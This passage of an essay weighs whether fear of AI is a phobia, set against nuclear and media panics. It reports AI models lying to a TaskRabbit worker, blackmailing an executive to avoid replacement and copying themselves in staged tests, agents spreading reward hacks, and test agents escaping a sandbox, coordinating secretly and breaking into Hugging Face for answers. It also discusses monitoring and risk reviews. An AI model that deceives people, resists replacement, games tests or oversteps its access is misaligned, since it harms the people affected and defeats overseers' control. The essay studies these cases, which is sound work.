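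*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that used random samples rather than volunteers. Question wording affected the results, since many people chose a middle answer when one was offered, but every survey found more negative than positive views of AI. An AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of Americans hold that view.

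Concern also follows politics, which suggests that arguments alone don't determine it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The technical arguments about misalignment are the same for both parties, so trust in companies or in the government in power may be part of the explanation.

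Concern that AI could end humanity is common when pollsters ask about it. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser infers that 73% believe this risk exists. That is probably right, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1% could reasonably say they are very concerned. Like the questionnaires about AI anxiety, the poll doesn't separate fear from a calm judgement of danger.

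Everyday worries are at least as widespread. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to a Bentley-Gallup poll that Semafor reported in 2026. In February, the Pew Research Center found that a majority expected AI to put their personal information at risk. Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Few of the Americans in Brewer and colleagues' 2020 survey mentioned an AI takeover unprompted, though more might do so now. A clerk who expects software to replace her fears what her employer will do with a machine that works as intended, which is not the fear Asimov named.

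## What observation of AI systems shows about the danger feared

Whether people's worry about AI is out of proportion depends on what AI systems do, which polls don't measure. Researchers have seen models lie and blackmail in staged tests, and in July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into a real company's computer systems. Sceptics reply that people who retell such episodes leave out how much of the behaviour humans arranged.

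### The TaskRabbit story

The science writer Amanda Gefter made the sceptics' case in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). She argues that we learn more about ourselves than about language models from our stories of machines that want to survive and manipulate people.

Her main example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television and repeated in the *New York Times*. In his version, OpenAI asked its model GPT-4 to solve a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 couldn't do it, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked a worker for help. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha. One of the programme's hosts called this terrifying.

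Gefter checked the story against transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, gave it a credit card, and instructed it to call itself Mary Brown. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf, and when it lost track of the job, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI left these prompts and interventions out of GPT-4's system card, the document that describes a model's training and failures. Harari's version is nearly identical to the card's.

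Gefter's account also misdescribed how humans guided the model, and Quanta Magazine corrected the passage on 14 April. In the corrected version, the researchers still supplied the plan, the false name and the money, so Harari's story remains misleading.

But nobody told GPT-4 to claim a vision impairment. Gefter grants that this is perhaps a little scary, but explains that the internet is full of accounts of the trouble visually impaired people have with captchas, so the claim was a statistically likely thing for Mary Brown to say. She is probably right about where the words came from, but the worker still got a false answer to a direct question, and no human had written it. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie when a task called for one, though poor evidence that it could devise a scheme by itself.

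### Do the machines want to survive?

Gefter also examines a story Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in July 2025. Hinton said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter found transcripts of a similar test by Apollo Research. The researchers had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email explaining that the company had given up that goal and was therefore replacing it. A model that only follows instructions and a model with a drive to survive might both resist replacement in that situation, so the test is little help in distinguishing them.

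Hinton answered Gefter with a version of instrumental convergence. He said that a sufficiently intelligent system will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. She put this to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who replied that people don't work that way. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, Mitchell said, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources so that nobody can stop them.

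The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a different objection to Hinton's argument. He thinks an AI could care about its survival only if, like a living cell, it had to keep itself going. Such a system would put its own existence ahead of any job we gave it. Today's chatbots don't have to keep themselves going, since a chatbot that writes the wrong words doesn't stop existing.

Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but misalignment doesn't require it. A thermostat turns on the heating when an open window cools the room, without caring about the temperature. Mitchell's objection is more relevant because it is about behaviour. It shows that intelligence doesn't necessarily lead a system to grab resources, but it leaves open how often trained AI systems will do so.

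Gefter concludes that we needn't fear AIs that develop a will to live and then trick or destroy us, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." Later events have not shown AIs developing a will to live, but they have made that exception more worrying.

### Staged tests and cheating agents

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to a firm's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of the runs in one version. Some models did so even when the researchers had given them no goal that being replaced would interfere with, which partly answers Gefter's complaint about the Apollo test.

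The scenario was still highly artificial. The researchers deliberately removed gentler ways for the model to prevent its replacement and made the affair hard to miss. A system trained on novels might treat a secret revealed early in a scenario as something it is supposed to use later. Lynch and colleagues also knew of no case in which a model had done this in real use.

Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting for the researchers, since we would then expect more blackmail in the runs it had identified as tests. However, what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

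In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid studied cheating, a more ordinary fault, in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

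These were experiments, and cheating on a task is far less serious than a catastrophe. But they show that a company could test one agent at a time, find it honest, and still learn very little about how hundreds of them will behave together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find security flaws in software. The test computers were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents reached it. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained some private data and login credentials. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human had directed them to do it.

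The agents broke in to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Most of the agents had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they had read about the test online and concluded that a correct answer would not be enough to pass. In OpenAI's version of the test it was enough, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

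OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns: cheating for a higher score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. It illustrated the first with the racing boat from Clark's speech about a "real and mysterious creature". The fourth resembles what Vaid found. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation and paused, then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO".

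Frankenstein's creature kills out of grievance, whereas these agents were trying to score well on a test. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that they were trying to save themselves.

The incident bears on Mitchell's cup of coffee example. Some agents set aside their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group later, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Hinton's claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave this way looks too strong, and so does the suggestion that such behaviour is a fantasy modelled on greedy corporations.

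OpenAI had switched off many of its usual protections for the test. It later found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. It also later calculated that its current monitoring system, which was not used on the test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both figures are OpenAI's own. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, investigated the models' behaviour independently.

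Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models around the same time. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test onto the open internet. In the other cases, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

Gefter suspects that companies publish frightening stories about their products because fear is good advertising. That explanation fits this case badly, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models. Companies can also have reasons to play an incident down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's charge that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence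 of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused some training in August to improve its safeguards. In late September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got past the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

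A visit to a chatbot is a very mild escape, and the other incidents that came out that week were mild too. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any private information.

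The pause shows that OpenAI's managers thought the problem was serious enough to stop work, but it doesn't measure the danger. They also did what Asimov expected engineers to do with a faulty safety valve, and now run frontier training without live internet access. But Asimov's argument assumed that engineers would fit the valve before anyone used the cooker, and here the agents found the faults before the engineers did.

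### How low the risk was, and why

Nobody died at Hugging Face, and estimates of the risk of something far worse come mostly from the companies themselves. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had since raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

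METR reviewed that rating in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

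Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A defender of the "Frankenstein complex" label can fairly use the first part of this verdict. If a woman is terrified that one of those models will end the world before Christmas, METR's best guess is a good reason to tell her that her fear is excessive, but a much weaker reason to tell her that later models will be safe. Similarly, when a flood is unlikely because the reservoir is half empty, engineers have learned little about whether the dam would hold if the reservoir filled.

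AI companies are trying to make their models more capable, so limited capabilities may not remain a reason for calm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in that area. If AI systems speed up AI research, the period in which limited capabilities keep them safe will be shorter.

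The evidence does not show that catastrophe is near, either. Failing to rule out misalignment is different from finding it, and the reviewers who criticised Anthropic's methods still thought the risk was low. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not put themselves beyond human control. Once OpenAI's staff noticed the break-in, they stopped the test and restricted access to the model that had done most of the damage.

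The better the tests are, the more reassuring this evidence is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some reasons why its conclusions might be wrong. Models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the tests.

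Some people who work on AI alignment are relaxed about present systems but alarmed about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and thought he might trust one model's considered values over a typical human's, but he remained very worried about future alignment. He wrote this before the incidents of 2026 and might be less generous now. Still, someone with a complex about machines would probably be uneasy about current systems too.

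### Behaviour learned from stories

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many stories about rogue AI. A model placed in a scene with an AI, a plan to shut it down and a compromising secret may simply continue the scene as a thriller writer would. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that training AI on text saying it will betray people teaches it to do so.

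Researchers can control what a language model reads about AI, which is hard to do with people because nearly everyone has heard stories about dangerous machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models on different amounts of text about AI. Models trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI gave more misaligned answers when asked what they would do in various situations. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training as a helpful assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them. The size of the effect in the largest systems is uncertain, because the models were small by current standards and were tested on answering questions rather than carrying out tasks.

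Anthropic found something similar by accident. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described an early version that sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's own experiments, and even mentioned a fictional company from it. Transcripts of the experiment had got into the training data, and Anthropic trained the model further to correct this. The source in this case was safety research rather than Hollywood films. People who write about AI risk may therefore be adding slightly to the problem they describe, although studying it requires some writing about it.

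Fiction can't explain all of the misbehaviour. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident does not mention fiction. The racing boat is a clearer case, because the system steering it learned by scoring points in a video game and was never trained on stories.

Even if a model learned blackmail entirely from thrillers, it would do its victim the same harm, because a model playing the part of a rogue AI can still send a real email. Mitchell, who thinks talk of an AI survival instinct is an illusion, told Gefter that models with access to people's money could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

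If training on film scripts influenced how AI systems behave, that would also weaken one step in the debunking argument against frightened filmgoers, the assumption that films about killer robots have no connection with real machines. This influence would not justify the fear of a man who has only seen *The Terminator* and knows nothing about training data, but he might be right by luck, because he and the machine would have learned from the same story.

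The origin matters for fixing the behaviour. If it comes from stories, developers can filter the training text or add better examples, as Tice and colleagues did. If it comes from rewarding the wrong thing, as with the boat that went round in circles, they have to change the rewards, because removing films about robots from the training data would not help.

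## Earlier fears that were called phobias or panics

People who think fear of AI is exaggerated often point out that radio, comic books and nuclear power frightened people too. People who take the fear seriously cite asbestos and leaded petrol in response. Both sides are assuming something about how often such fears turn out to be wrong. A reliable figure for this could be a starting point for estimating AI's danger without relying on films.

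### Nuclear phobia

Robert DuPont, an American psychiatrist who specialised in phobias, became interested in nuclear power when a journalist asked him to watch 13 hours of television news about it, broadcast over 11 years. In an interview, Frontline's *Dr. Robert DuPont*, he recalled that the reporters told "what if" stories about what had almost happened or might happen next, and hardly ever described something that had happened. In a 1980 report he diagnosed "nuclear phobia", and when the interviewer later asked whether the nation's fear was a "mass pathology", he agreed. In 1984 the US Energy Department agreed to pay him $85,000 to find out whether people could get over the fear, according to The Press' *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984).

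DuPont did ask whether the danger was real. He visited many nuclear plants and judged the industry's safety record outstanding. He also said that fear should fit the facts of the risk, and that drug users needed more fear. But he wanted journalists to assess risks by counting deaths, which works for car crashes but is a poor guide to rare disasters. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that a study in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, put the chance of such an accident between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs. The estimates spanned a factor of 100 and left out human error.

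DuPont proposed to treat the public by exposure, as he treated people who were afraid of lifts. He wanted Americans to tour nuclear plants, and even thought the plants belonged in the middle of big cities. But he also said that familiarity reduces fear of anything, however dangerous, and gave cigarettes as his best example. Nuclear workers were so relaxed that managers had to threaten to fire them to get safety checks done. If he was right about familiarity, touring a badly run plant would also have made visitors calmer.

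Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, tested the diagnosis by questioning 210 students about the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Opponents of nuclear power were no more anxious about ageing, dependency or death than people who accepted it, and protesters were less anxious about dependency. People who believed the experts' assurances about safety were more likely to accept the plants. Students are not typical of Americans, and someone with a phobia of reactors might not be anxious about ageing. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the opponents were simply anxious people.

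### Dread, control and unfamiliarity

DuPont thought nuclear power frightened people because an accident would be catastrophic, somebody else controlled the plants, and most people were unfamiliar with them and didn't feel they needed them. The psychologist Paul Slovic arrived at a similar list by asking people to rate many hazards, but he didn't treat it as a list of symptoms. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he reported that experts' judgements of risk closely followed the number of deaths they expected each year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk also depended on how much dread a hazard inspired, how new and poorly understood it was, and how much control people had over it.

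Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but a country could reasonably prefer the first, whose losses it could absorb and learn from. Unfamiliarity is also a fair reason for caution when it means that nobody can estimate the risk well. Lack of control is a weaker reason for caution. As DuPont said, airline passengers feel less safe than drivers even though trained pilots and mechanics make them much safer.

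The public's fear of radiation depends on the source. According to *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012), people rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as less risky than those experts do. A true phobia of radiation would presumably include X-rays.

### Radiophobia after Chernobyl

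In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The next year two Soviet scientists, L. A. Ilyin and O. A. Pavlovsky, introduced the term "radiation phobia syndrome" in a report on the accident. Adolph Kharash, of Moscow State University, objected that the term described people's normal impulse to protect themselves and their worry about their children as a kind of delirium. Writers still use a shorter word, "radiophobia", for exaggerated fear of radiation.

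Some of the fear about Chernobyl was exaggerated. *The lingering ghost of Chernobyl*, an article in the nuclear industry trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, cites a UN committee's count of fewer than 50 deaths attributable to the accident. New Eastern Europe (2021) cites a 2004 UN-backed estimate of about 4,000 premature deaths, which is higher because it is a forecast rather than a count. The fear also did harm. The trade magazine article blames stigma and fatalism for increases in suicide, alcoholism and mental illness among evacuees and clean-up workers.

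But some people had good reason to be afraid. Doctors diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had drunk contaminated milk as children or adolescents, according to the Health Physics Society's *Chernobyl*. Most of them recovered. Potassium iodide pills could have protected their thyroid glands, but the authorities were trying to keep the accident secret and gave none to the people living nearby. A mother near Chernobyl who refused to give her children milk that May was right, whatever people called her fear. After the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, DuPont complained in NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011) that people in California were taking the same pills, and he was right too, because California is on the other side of the Pacific. Somebody had to measure the fallout to know which precautions were sensible.

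Soviet officials would have had reasons to prefer a psychological explanation. According to an article from the AAUP, an association of American professors, they insisted that the accident had harmed only the two dozen firefighters who died of radiation poisoning, and calls for a large long-term study at first failed. A researcher writing in Physics World describes Ukrainian files from 1986 to 1991 in which doctors reported widespread chronic illness. The files don't prove that radiation caused the illness, but attributing a complaint to phobia gives officials an excuse not to investigate it.

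### Stories older than fission

The historian Spencer Weart traced the imagery of nuclear energy back to medieval alchemy. Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited* summarises his argument that stories of nuclear disaster reuse an old plot, in which a magician or alchemist pries into nature's secrets and releases a power he can't control. Weart connects this plot with Faust, and Asimov made the same connection for the robot stories he disliked. On the day an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, a radio broadcaster said, "For all we know we have created a Frankenstein." Few fears have clearer roots in fiction, but the danger was real, as the bomb had just killed tens of thousands of people.

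The old stories can't explain when the fear spread, either. In Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a review of Weart's later book, David Ropeik describes 1930s films in which Flash Gordon and a singing cowboy face radioactive villains. Yet three quarters of the headlines about radiation in American magazines from 1900 to 1940 were neutral or evenly divided between good news and bad. The fear grew after the bombs fell on Japan, and again after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Even so, three quarters of Americans supported nuclear power in 1956. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), 58% were willing to have a plant in their community in 1971, but by 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, 63% were opposed.

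The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, dismissed public fears as hysterical. This may have made critics more hostile. In Weart's view, the commission's methods turned "modest skeptics into embittered enemies".

Ropeik argues that nuclear fear pushed America towards coal, and that air pollution from coal has killed hundreds of thousands of people. If so, nuclear fear is a better example of a harmful technopanic than anything in the 2024 primer on AI, because it did far more damage than the reactors. Hansen and Tickner doubt that fear was the main cause. By late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred or cancelled 131 of 191 planned reactors, largely because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. DuPont would answer that fear had made the reactors expensive by forcing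 the industry to spend more on safety than made sense. Both explanations are probably partly true, so fear can't be blamed for all the deaths from coal.

### Radio, comic books and looms

Fears about entertainment look sillier in retrospect. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to chronic alcoholics. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Politicians restricted the comics, but aggression among teenagers continued.

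Orben named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages:

1. People become alarmed about what a new technology is doing, usually to children.
2. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start again from crude questions, such as whether smartphones cause depression, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology.
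4. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and the alarm moves on to it.

By Orben's account, these panics faded without evidence settling them. People stopped worrying about radio when they had something newer to worry about. Preston was very probably wrong, but a fear can fade without having been mistaken. Orben writes that if truly harmful technologies don't exist yet, they are "just a matter of time". Her cases also resemble the fear of losing control of AI only loosely, because radio and comic books can't act on their own, for example by breaking into a company's computers.

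An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, applies the historical argument to AI. It says that progress has always met with scepticism or even neophobia, an irrational fear of anything new, and gives the examples of mechanised looms, electricity, television, robots and personal computers. It argues that all of them eventually brought great advantages and that AI is merely "the new bogeyman". Electricity is an odd example, because it does kill people, and homes are safer because engineers took that danger seriously. Despite calling AI a bogeyman, the article also warns that human beings may misuse it and may themselves cause the mass destruction of life on Earth.

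The Luddites don't fit the diagnosis either. By the article's own account, they were trying to protect their jobs.

A reader responded to the article with a longer list that includes old complaints about novels, the waltz, chess and umbrellas. The list is funny partly because the reader left out the warnings that came true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections that deal mostly with warnings that came true. The agency's 2001 volume dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898 and about CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. Every case in that volume was a hazard that authorities had failed to prevent despite early warnings. The editors had also asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

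Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume to fill this gap. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against scientific reviews. To accept it as a false alarm, they required that regulators had acted, and that later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist. They sorted the cases as follows:

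| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but that is a share of alleged false alarms, not of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of false alarm, most of which came from a few publications. Their definition also excludes the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism because no regulator acted on it, which makes sense in a study of regulation, though the fear was just as mistaken. If we count all 11 unregulated alarms as false, the share rises to 17%, and if every unsettled danger also proved imaginary, it would be 53%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

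The chapter is better evidence about people who dismiss warnings. Almost a third of the dangers they had called false alarms were real, including damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. So when a commentator calls a danger an unfounded scare, that alone is little reason to stop worrying about it.

A false alarm needn't be foolish either. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner count this as one of their four false alarms, but they doubt that it was an overreaction, given what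 scientists knew and how many people might have died.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Combining these collections would not show how often such fears are mistaken. The INSEAD article lists technologies that turned out well, and the European Environment Agency's first volume lists hazards that turned out badly, so the proportion of mistaken fears in the total would depend mainly on how many examples each writer collected.

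Even with a complete list of warnings, it would be hard to judge which were right, because a risk claim is about probability. Suppose experts correctly estimate that each of ten technologies has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. On average, nine of the ten won't cause one, and a historian could call those nine warnings panics even though the estimates were correct.

Successful precautions can also make the original danger look imaginary. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of CFCs. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The people who escaped these illnesses don't know who they are, and anyone who looks only at the harm that occurred may conclude that scientists exaggerated the danger. If developers or governments prevent an AI disaster, people could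 conclude that the risk of AI was exaggerated too.

Extinction leaves no one to record it. If 100 civilisations each built a technology with a 10% chance of wiping out its builders, about ten would disappear. Historians in the rest would correctly report that no warning of extinction had ever come true, and survivors would report the same thing if the chance had been 1% or 50%. Human historians are in the same position. Philosophers disagree about how much a species can infer from its own survival, but that survival is a weak reason to dismiss a new warning.

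The missing record doesn't justify a high estimate either. Smaller accidents and near misses do leave survivors who can study them. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about whether people could lose control of AI than the history of comic books is.
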